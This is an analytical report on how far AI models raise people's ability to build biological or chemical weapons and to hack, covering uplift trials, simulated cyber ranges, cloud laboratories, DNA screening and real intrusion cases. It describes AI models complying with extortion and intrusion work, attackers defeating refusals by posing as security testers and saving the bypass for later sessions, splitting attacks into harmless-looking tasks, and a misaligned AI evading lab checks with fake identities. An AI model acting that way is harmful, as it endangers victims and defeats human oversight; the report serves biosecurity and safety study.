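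Earlier tests found less benefit from AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares published studies of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a 2024 study, teams playing attackers did not do significantly better with AI than with the web alone. An Anthropic study that year found no significant gain among 30 experts. A later controlled trial measured gains of 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4, close to the doubling or tripling that Amodei describes. The only laboratory tests in the comparison before Active Site's had eight and ten participants, too few to show whether lab results are also improving.

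AI companies use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 applies to a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of weapon and use them with potentially catastrophic results.
- CB-2 applies to a model that can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, so that a well-funded team would no longer have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

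In its June 2026 system card, the safety report published with Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, although it says it is difficult to be fully confident. It concluded that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2 because the model was too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. Mythos 5 could still probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve its chances. The CB-1 decision is precautionary, so it is compatible with a trial in which few beginners succeeded.

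The strongest single sign Anthropic found that Mythos 5 might be approaching CB-2 came from an exercise in crop defence. Three plant-disease specialists and three general microbiologists, all with doctorates and each paired with a partner skilled in using AI, designed defences against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours, and the judges estimated that producing such plans without AI would have taken an average of 72.5 working days.

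Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But there were only six teams, and if every ranking of them were equally likely, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. No team worked without AI, so the 72.5 days are the judges' guess, and they cover only planning. If the guess is right, it implies planning about 36 times as fast as without AI, assuming eight-hour days. If planning were a fifth of a project and people did the rest at their usual pace, the whole project would be only about 1.24 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

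Anthropic also ran a trial of AI help with chemical weapons. People without relevant expertise did significantly better with the model than with the internet alone, but the model gave more help to users who already knew more. What a person can do unaided therefore still matters in the earlier formula for assisted capability. If AI amplifies skill more than it replaces it, the first people to become dangerous with AI help would be trained scientists, whom Hong and colleagues did not test.

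No one seems to have reported results yet from a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The nearest thing is a small planning exercise in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company asked beginners to plan the reconstruction of a virus with either an early version of its model Beam or another company's model, Kimi K3. Experts had listed 14 features that a workable plan should have. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two models can show what Beam adds to the existing danger, but not how either model compares with the internet alone. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

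### Working scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All of these people were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers had kept the researcher on its weakest models, which the company judged gave limited, mainly clerical help. In another, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour. The application concerned weakening a virus, and the classifiers did not block it. In a third, virologists reached Claude through a reseller's platform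 that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude refused a request, the platform passed it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days.

Without evidence of intent, it is impossible to say whether most of these cases are misuse. Vaccine research and weapons research can look the same in the requests an AI company receives. The scientists themselves may not know that their work is for weapons. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

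In these cases, skilled people saved time, which is a weaker effect than giving unskilled people a skill. The cases also show that some trained people will work to get around safeguards. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It takes the five cases as evidence that significant dual-use research is under way, but does not infer that an attack using Claude is imminent.

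### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

Hacking tests often don't include beginners. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker needs 32 steps to get from a first survey of the network to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a second range focused on systems that control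 industrial equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The increase from three successes to six is weak evidence of progress by itself. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance in more than a third of such comparisons. The first completion of Cooling Tower and the results on AISI's shorter tasks are better evidence. The newer version succeeded every time on the six longest of these tasks, each of which AISI estimates would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-6 Astra later took over part of another simulated network, which is further evidence of progress.

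A small gain in reliability is enough to produce such a jump. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30% of its attempts would succeed at each step with probability

$$0.3^{1/32} \approx 96.3\%$$

and one that finished 60% would need about 98.4%. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real steps vary in difficulty.

AISI tested what Mythos Preview could do when a person supplied an objective and network access and the model supplied all the hacking skill. The test did not measure uplift, because no beginners took part, but this ability matters more than uplift if an attacker plans to leave an agent to work alone. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems once somebody has got it inside the network. An attacker without technical skill might still struggle to get it inside, and some of the work in real attacks happens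 outside the computer.

### Why hacking skill gives way sooner

When a hacking agent runs a command, it gets text output within seconds and can immediately try something else if the command fails. At a laboratory bench, the AI depends on what a beginner notices and reports. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. A mistake may also become visible only days later, when the cells have died.

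If each failed attempt in the laboratory takes three working days, a beginner would get 13 attempts in a trial of 39 sessions. If a failed attempt on a computer takes three minutes, an agent would get 480 in a day. Even with equal skill, the agent would have far more chances to find something that works.

This difference depends more on the kind of task than on the field. The three tasks on which agents beat expert biologists all produced results that a computer could check. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly concludes from the trials that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Weapons that depend on software also need physical tests. Anthropic's threat report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. A test firing appears to have failed,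 and within hours the group was asking Claude why.

The models in AISI's tests already worked alone, so a misaligned AI with the same ability could hack without a human attacker, but for laboratory work it would need robots or human helpers. Hong and colleagues' trial is a rough test of Greenblatt's example of an escaped AI and its cult, because it had unskilled people do lab work with advice from capable models. That arrangement worked badly in 2025. A later AI might be a better teacher, and it could pick its helpers and keep them for longer than eight weeks. But if beginners often fail at lab work even with good advice, that limit slows both human attackers and an AI that depends on beginners.

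### What the tests leave out

AISI's two ranges had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. On a real network, an intruder who sets off an alarm may be locked out partway through the attack, so a completion rate measured without defenders is likely to be too high. AISI said in April that it was planning ranges with monitoring and real-time responses. Its cap on computing biases the rate in the opposite direction, because the models were still making progress when they reached it.

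Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But they worked under restrictions that an attacker would not face. They could not study the tasks at home, ask an expert for help or hire anyone, and the models changed only when a company released a new one during the trial.

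The participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, but 25 of the 153 still dropped out or missed too many sessions. A committed terrorist might persist for years, while the impatient loner whom Amodei describes might give up sooner than a paid student. Nobody in either test had to fear arrest. An attacker who fears the police may avoid asking an AI plain questions or ordering conspicuous materials, and so get less help from the same model than a volunteer does.

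In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a co-author of the laboratory trial writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. The author wants a new trial about every six months, along with pilot studies of how much AI helps experts, which will be much harder to design. The author thinks the main obstacle, ahead of cost, is a shortage of people who can run the trials well.

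## Cloud laboratories and robots as substitutes for an attacker's hands

The beginners in Active Site's trial did the laboratory work themselves, and most failed even with AI advice. A cloud laboratory would do much of that work for them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes one as an automated laboratory that people run remotely through software, while robots carry out the experiments and return the data. If attackers could use such laboratories freely, the need to do physical work might no longer limit them. But they would have to go through a company whose staff can see what they order.

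### From opening an account to getting results

According to *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (2025), by Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, who work with the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, a customer opening a cloud lab account usually gives personal details, a commercial or academic affiliation and a means of payment. This step adds an obstacle for an attacker, because the company's staff can ask who the customer is.

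The customer then designs an experiment in the provider's software, which translates it into instructions for machines. Some providers also offer a language model that suggests changes. The software standardises the procedure, so the customer needs less skill. Brockmann and colleagues say the customer must still know enough laboratory science to set the experiment's aims and foresee where it might fail.

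Some experiments use materials that the provider keeps in stock. For others, the customer sends samples or orders them from another company. A cloud laboratory helps an attacker least with obtaining materials the provider doesn't stock. Suppliers, carriers and the staff who open the parcel all handle them.

Robots then run the experiment. The Guardian reported in 2022 that at one company, Strateos, magnetic conveyor belts carried samples between machines, and robot arms loaded them. The robots replace the customer's hands and save attention, because nobody has to stand at a bench repeating the same movement. Technicians still have to supply and maintain the machines. The customer can often watch the data arrive and change the instructions, but cannot look at the dish. Brockmann and colleagues consider this a real handicap, because a person in the room can check quality more often and notice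 mistakes sooner.

At the end, the customer downloads a report, and the company may also ship back what the experiment produced. If the customer needs only data, nothing physical has to leave the building.

A small group could therefore develop and test a chemical or biological agent with fewer qualified people, leaving fewer who might talk. Brockmann and colleagues think the group could perhaps hide small amounts among a laboratory's other products. They consider undetected military-scale production highly unlikely, and expect production and weaponisation to remain significant hurdles. A government with few scientists and no advanced laboratory could gain more, because it could order through a real university and attract less suspicion.

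### Who can use one in 2026

Few people can use a cloud laboratory yet. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a biologist's 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names three main providers open to outside scientists and start-ups: Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks. The post was a reply to the podcast guest Rob Reid, who claimed that there were "dozens, maybe a hundred" cloud laboratories. Strateos has been moving toward installing its software at clients' own sites. RAND, a US research organisation, counted 15 cloud laboratory organisations worldwide in 2025, but the biologist believes most are internal platforms that outsiders cannot use.

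Emerald's contracts reportedly start at more than $250,000 a year. Each provider has its own programming language or software, and its staff consult extensively with new customers to adapt their experiments. Aum Shinrikyo could have afforded the fee, but it would have had to discuss what it wanted to grow with the provider's engineers.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of laboratory work these companies can automate. Brockmann and colleagues note that robots for some techniques are still missing. According to the forum post, automation is mainly worthwhile for testing many molecules or repeating one procedure many times. The biologist thinks much of the most sensitive work in biology is too specialised for automation, and worries more about contract research organisations, where human staff run experiments for clients.

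Someone who wants to avoid cloud laboratories can buy a small liquid-handling robot for about $16,000 and have an AI agent write its code, so no outside company sees the experiments. But these robots work with few other instruments, and the owner still needs biological know-how and has to fix the hardware when it fails. So for now, the robots that replace the most manual work belong to companies that can watch how customers use them.

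Access to cloud laboratories may widen. *Cloud LAB Act* (2026), a summary by the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, describes a bill that would have the National Science Foundation create a national network of them. The network would give researchers better access to instruments and produce data for training AI models.

### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

The best-documented case of an AI model running experiments this way is a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper way to make a fluorescent protein. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which produces proteins with the contents of broken-up cells, without growing living ones. The mixture has many ingredients that affect one another, so finding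 a good recipe takes many trials.

GPT-5 proposed recipes, the robots mixed and measured them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. Over six rounds in six months, the system tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates of 384 wells each. Including work outside those rounds, it tested about 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The best recipe cut the cost of the protein by 40%, from the previous record of $698 per gram to $422, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

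Each recipe filled four wells, so the six rounds involved about 118,000 reactions. If a person would need one minute to set up each reaction, the robots saved about 2,000 hours of manual labour, a full working year.

Ginkgo's staff still did much of the skilled work. They wrote all the robots' programs, prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and bought the commercially available new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. After the second round of redesign, they also improved the cell extract and the DNA that encoded the protein.

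Early on, identical reactions on the same plate gave very different results. GPT-5 recognised the problem from the numbers and criticised it in its notes, but the staff had to find out what was happening in the liquid and fix it. They tested the ingredients by hand and changed some of the solutions so that the machines could dispense them accurately. The typical variation on a plate then fell to 17%, from more than 40% in some early cases.

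The headline saving also relied on manual work, since the $422 figure comes from small tubes that staff filled by hand. In the robots' plates, the same recipe produced only about a tenth as much protein, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. Another recipe produced almost three times as much protein in the plates as the previous record for plates.

The published figures imply that the ingredients for a litre of the mixture cost about $1,283, down from $1,676, and that about five-sixths of the saving came from using less cell extract and DNA, by far the most expensive ingredients. Smith and colleagues list the lower amounts as standard for all their reactions, so the staff probably chose them. GPT-5 found other ingredients that gave a higher yield despite the smaller amounts, with some help from the improved extract and DNA.

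Before the fourth round, the team also gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and a paper describing the previous record, and the results improved sharply. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws, but this error rate of less than 1% does not measure how often GPT-5 made mistakes. Software had already rejected designs that the robots could not carry out, and the team had generated twice as many designs as it needed because it expected some to fail this check.

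Smith and colleagues tried one of the successful recipes on 12 other proteins, and six showed up clearly in a standard test. OpenAI acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one production system, and that laboratory work still needs experienced operators. It also says the ability to improve laboratory procedures may matter for biosecurity.

The experiment is evidence that AI and robots can replace a lot of repetitive work in a task with a clear numerical score. It is weak evidence about what an unskilled attacker could do, because GPT-5 had help from Ginkgo's engineers, who knew the equipment and wanted the project to succeed. An attacker would have to get similar help from people who did not know the real purpose.

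### What a provider can notice

Ginkgo's engineers had to understand the protein project to make it work, and such involvement is currently a strong safeguard against misuse. The forum post says that anyone who asked a cloud laboratory to make a pathogen would face "some awkward conversations", since providers ask about the procedure and its purpose.

Brockmann and colleagues are less confident. At least some providers have begun to screen the experiments that customers request, but telling legitimate research from a concealed weapons project is inherently difficult. Providers can look for known dangerous agents and ingredients, but there are few warning signs if a customer is developing something new. They can also ask for a business address and a university affiliation, but it is unclear how well they could verify them. Brockmann and colleagues expect such checks to hinder independent groups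 more than states or state-supported groups.

Personal scrutiny also takes more staff time as a provider grows. If staff spent one working day a year examining each customer, 50 customers would take 50 days, but 50,000 would need about 200 full-time reviewers. Cheap self-service access is part of the commercial appeal of cloud laboratories, but it would remove much of the contact that now protects them. AI could do some of the checking, but it would have the same thin evidence.

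Existing law covers cloud laboratories poorly. The Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate export controls on materials and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons, lists items that need an export licence. But a cloud laboratory can perform an experiment for a foreign customer without sending any listed item abroad. Governments disagree about whether letting somebody use controlled software online counts as an export, and data from early-stage experiments may fall under an exemption for basic research.

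Automated laboratories keep unusually good records, logging every action and all the data, which would help investigators reconstruct what a customer did. But in many countries prosecutors must prove that a company intended to break export rules, and that may be difficult when software handled almost the whole order.

Brockmann and colleagues want governments to contact cloud laboratories, write guidance for them and encourage them to train their staff. They cite a 2024 RAND commentary that calls for standard biosecurity measures across the industry. The forum post proposes that providers check the genetic material and the planned procedure, verify their customers and support common rules, so that a rejected customer cannot go to another company. According to the post, the present risk is low, but it is reasonable to start now because the automation will improve.

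In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose similar customer checks for AI tools that design proteins. They argue that filters on these tools work badly because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do. Their three-tier scheme borrows from the rules that require banks to verify customers to prevent money laundering. If a dangerous order can look harmless, knowing who placed it may be more useful than studying the order.

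### The 36 of 38 study

Companies that make DNA to order have more experience with screening than cloud laboratories do. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the US practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government.

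In a typical check, a company compares the DNA sequence a customer orders with a database of known sequences. If the closest match belongs to a harmful pathogen, the company's experts review the order. According to the Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, voluntary US government guidance from 2010 recommended that companies also screen the customer and follow up on suspicious orders.

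Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at MIT ran the test that Amodei cites, in which 36 of 38 providers filled a dangerous order. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt writes that his team found it surprisingly easy to buy fragments of the 1918 influenza virus's genes, even from companies that check their orders. The team had lightly disguised its orders. According to a University of Nebraska Medical Center report, the team obtained all the genetic material needed to recreate the virus, as well as the toxin ricin.

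The MIT study tested whether companies would notice a dangerous order, and 95% of them did not. It did not test whether the buyer could turn the fragments into a virus. In Active Site's trial, beginners did badly at assembling DNA, among other tasks, even with AI. Together, the two results show that a check on physical access to dangerous material failed, while much of the limit set by an attacker's lack of skill remained. The MIT study also describes the screening that companies used in October 2023, three years ago.

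US policy has changed several times since then. An October 2023 executive order required federal agencies to make recipients of their research funding buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, according to the Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports that both the Biden and Trump administrations have required federally funded researchers to use companies that screen. Politicians in both parties support making screening mandatory across the industry, but no rule required it when the report appeared in February 2026.

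A condition on research grants does not bind private buyers, or companies that sell nothing to funded researchers. Experts estimate that companies still fill about 20% of synthetic DNA orders without any screening, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and nobody formally checks whether the other orders are screened well. The estimate covers all orders, most of them from honest scientists, so it is a poor guide to how often attackers' orders go unscreened, since attackers have a reason to look for companies that do not screen.

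Other countries have similar gaps. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand include order screening, but that many providers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends universal screening.

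Nobody can tell from new rules alone whether companies have become better at catching disguised orders. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the US research consortium EBRC, describes a plan to test providers again in 2024 and 2025, using different kinds of customers and sequences of varying risk. Such a test can show whether a company investigates a suspicious customer, as well as whether it recognises a sequence.

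### Whether a misaligned AI could be the customer

Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes ordering materials and running laboratory equipment through a computer, so a misaligned system of that kind could do the online part of a cloud laboratory order. Signing up would be harder, because providers expect an identifiable customer with an affiliation, a way to pay and somebody to talk to. GPT-6 Astra invented fake identities in AISI's simulation, but those only had to deceive software developers online. A human attacker can use their real name and job, and can attend a meeting.

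An AI that already works for a legitimate customer would not have to sign up with a cloud laboratory. GPT-5 sent its designs to Ginkgo through a channel OpenAI and Ginkgo had built for it. If a model in that position pursued an aim of its own, its orders would come from a customer the provider already trusted. A dishonest employee of that customer would have the same advantage, but an outside attacker would first have to get hired or break into the customer's systems.

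The software accepted GPT-5's designs only if they used approved ingredients in set amounts, and people decided which ingredients to add. These restrictions limit a misaligned model and a dishonest employee equally, but they also slow honest research. The team got better results after giving GPT-5 more information and tools, and other companies will have the same reason to loosen such restrictions. Whether people remain an obstacle to a misaligned AI in the laboratory therefore depends partly on how much convenience users are willing to give up.

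A person who orders something illegal from a cloud laboratory leaves records that could send them to prison, and may decide against it for that reason. Police cannot arrest an AI, so a complete log that nobody reads until afterwards would do more to deter a human attacker than to stop a misaligned AI.

When a cloud laboratory's results include physical material as well as data, somebody has to receive a parcel and work with its contents. A human attacker can do this alone, though not necessarily well. An AI without a robot of its own would need a person to do it, and that person might ask questions.

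## Case reports of AI-assisted hacking and the work people still did

Hackers rarely need to do physical work or obtain materials, so physical constraints limit them much less than they limit someone making a weapon in a laboratory. Hackers are limited mainly by skill, numbers and attention, and reports of real intrusions give some idea of how far AI has weakened each limit. The useful details in these reports are who chose the targets, did the technical work, approved the risky steps and used the stolen data.

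Most of these accounts are threat reports, which AI developers and security companies publish about attackers they have discovered. An AI developer can read what an attacker asked its model to do, but it normally can't see the attacker's other tools or what later happened to any stolen data. A security company may recover the attacker's files, but only if the attacker left them exposed.

AI had a small part in the early cases. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models for background research, translation and help with code. People still ran the attacks, and OpenAI thought its models gave the hackers little that they couldn't get from other tools.

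### One criminal and 17 victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to carry out attacks as well as prepare them. The criminal stole organisations' data and threatened to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The ransom demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 and were occasionally higher.

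The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running Claude as a programming agent, and falsely claimed to be an authorised security tester. Claude scanned thousands of systems for vulnerable ones, helped break into networks, wrote malicious software and sorted the stolen files. It also did work that calls for business judgement, such as reading victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, writing the ransom notes, and drawing up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or threatening individuals named in the data.

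Anthropic's descriptions of who was in charge differ. Jacob Klein, who heads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic wrote that people in such operations had been "very much in the loop". Both descriptions can be true, because a model can carry out every stage while a person directs each one. But Anthropic emphasized the human role more once it had a more autonomous case for comparison.

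The experts in the ransomware study disagreed about whether AI could make victims more likely to pay. This criminal evidently thought it was worth basing a demand on the victim's accounts. Anthropic lists the demands but no payments, so the case doesn't show whether the tailoring worked.

### A state campaign with three approval points

The more autonomous case was the Chinese espionage campaign used earlier to estimate 26 tasks per operator. Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002, short for "Generative Threat Group" 1002. It noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

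People chose the targets. Claude then surveyed the networks with almost no guidance, looked for weaknesses, and wrote up what it had found. The operators made three kinds of decision after that:

- whether to move from surveying a network to attacking it;
- whether Claude could use stolen login details to go further into the network;
- which data to take and keep.

After collecting the intelligence it wanted, the group seems to have handed its access to other teams, whose work would not appear in Claude's records.

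Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the "total effort". Total effort is the broader measure, since it also includes choosing targets and approving steps. If people did all of that as well as 10 to 20% of the tactical work, their share of the total must have been somewhat higher than 10 to 20%. Anthropic inferred the split from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which would not show work people did without Claude, such as checking a stolen password by hand or discussing targets with a superior.

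The group also had to write software that passed tasks to Claude and kept track of the results. This work only has to be done once, so it matters in a small campaign but hardly at all in a large one. If it took 500 hours, it would add about 17 hours per target across 30 targets, and less than two across 300. The amount of work needed is also shrinking, since Anthropic found several attackers in 2026 using free, publicly available programs that do much the same job.

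The earlier question was who divides an attack into innocent-looking parts, since an AI given that job might refuse. Here, ordinary program code, which cannot refuse, recorded the progress of the attack and combined the results, while each Claude session got a task that looked legitimate by itself. But Claude also did some of the dividing.

The operators had to weed out false claims, including login details that didn't work and public information presented as an important discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

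Independent researchers disputed Anthropic's disclosure because the company published no indicators of compromise, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). Such indicators are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders can search for in their own records. Nobody but Anthropic had detected the campaign. The company also had a commercial interest, since it used its own report to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence.

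Those doubts apply more to the 80 to 90% figure than to the basic events. Anthropic had little to gain by inventing an episode in which spies fooled its model for weeks, so the events are fairly believable. The figure is one company's estimate, and a high number makes both the threat and the product look more impressive.

### Nine Mexican agencies and 5,317 commands

The evidence for the best-documented case comes from the attackers' own records rather than an AI company's account. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, recovered the records from servers the attackers had used to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax authority. It described the breach in *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026) in February and published a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions*.

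Gambit Security counted 195 million "identities and detailed tax records" in the stolen data. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total must include companies, dead taxpayers or duplicates. Gambit's post ends by recommending investment in recovery from attacks, which is the company's business.

The campaign ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Check Point Research reports that, in the recovered record, 1,088 prompts from the attacker led to 5,317 commands that AI executed in 34 sessions. The attacker used Claude Code interactively to get into systems and move through them, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the data that came back. GPT-4.1's output was the basis for new Claude tasks. Claude ran about 75% of the remote commands, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*.

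The attackers sent about one prompt for every five commands, and an average of 32 prompts per session, so somebody was steering quite closely. But if reading a result and typing the next prompt took two minutes, all 1,088 prompts would have taken a person about 36 hours, or four hours per agency. The two minutes are a guess, and the estimate leaves out preparation and anything the attackers did without AI. Even at ten minutes a prompt, the total would be about 180 hours, roughly a month of full-time work for one person.

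It isn't clear whether one person carried out the attacks. Check Point Research and Hackread describe a single operator, but Gambit Security wrote in February of "a small group of individuals". A log of prompts doesn't show how many people typed them. The difference matters for how much the number of people involved limits misuse, although even a small group is few people to attack nine agencies in under two months.

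Claude warned the user about malicious intent before it eventually complied, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Gambit Security says the attackers got past Claude's refusals in about 40 minutes by posing as legitimate testers. According to Check Point Research, the attackers did not have to repeat the effort, because later sessions inherited the rules and techniques they had saved for Claude to follow. Anthropic banned the accounts involved after Gambit made its claims.

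A forty-minute delay is trivial in a seven-week campaign, but it could have been enough to stop someone less persistent, and such people do not appear in reports of successful breaches. Cases like this one show that refusals failed to stop a determined attacker, but we cannot tell from them how many others gave up in the first half hour.

Sometimes a refusal changes what an attacker does without stopping the operation. Anthropic describes a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Its operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

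### The water utility

One victim of the Mexican campaign was a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, helped Gambit examine the intrusion and published its findings in *AI in the Breach*. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. After breaking into the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to gather information about the network. Claude found a server that connected that network to systems that monitor and control industrial equipment, identified its function and classed it as an important target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long series of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the industrial systems.

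People had chosen the utility, but Claude identified the most dangerous thing inside it, using specialist knowledge the attacker lacked. The attempt then failed because Claude could not guess a password, which is a common kind of defence. This fits what the simulated experts in the ransomware study expected of a well-defended network.

Dragos warns against reading too much into the case. It has not seen AI autonomously compromise or disrupt infrastructure in the real attacks it has investigated, and it thinks current models offer attackers no new methods specific to industrial systems. One might expect a security company to exaggerate the danger, so this caution carries some weight. Dragos does think defenders have less time, because Claude identified the industrial link within hours and a person would normally have needed considerably longer.

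### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

Single cases like these may be unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a wider sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies 13,873 observed actions using a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

The accounts mostly used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 67% used it for help with malicious software, while only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The typical user in 2025 was therefore closer to a programmer getting help with malicious software than to GTG-1002.

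The study counts requests rather than successful attacks, so it doesn't show that people did the later stages themselves. An account holder who never asked Claude for help inside a network may have worked by hand, used another tool, or never entered a network.

Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the user seemed to pose, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Between the two halves, requests for help developing tools fell by 12%, while requests connected with finding accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%. That suggests a shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out.

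The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. Their selection of accounts may have too, because they included only those with enough detail to classify. If Anthropic's investigators got better at documenting serious cases, the share of serious cases in the sample would rise even if attackers had not changed.

The users' apparent technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score ($r = 0.28$), accounting for about 8% of the variation. If AI merely amplified what hackers already knew, the correlation should have been stronger. But it may be weak because the analysts judged skill from activity on Anthropic's own services, where a beginner with Claude's help can look competent.

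GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, though it used about 30 of the catalogued methods, no more than many medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its software let Claude go from one step to the next without waiting for a person. Guru and colleagues point out that the standard catalogue has no entry for this.

### Spies, students and a hacktivist

Five more hacking cases, all from between December 2025 and August 2026, come from Anthropic's September 2026 report. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with its stronger Mythos and Fable models. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what attackers could do with the best AI of 2026. Anthropic also says it picked the most notable cases, not typical ones.

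It is hard to say how much people did in GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage operation. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and Anthropic's findings match public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it if they had. The human operator intervened in the phishing emails that got the group into its targets' accounts mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

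People directed some parts of the GTG-20006 operation closely, adjusted others occasionally and left the rest alone. When Anthropic compares levels of autonomy at the end of its account of hacking, it uses GTG-20006 as its example of an operation in which a person made every individual targeting decision. In the same passage, it says that some of the group's theft of stored files ran on a schedule with no human involvement.

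Criminals whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment, came closer to leaving the technical work to AI. After one of them broke into a software provider, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting access credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The operators often gave Claude a general goal and may not have understood the systems they were stealing from, but people still made the extortion demands.

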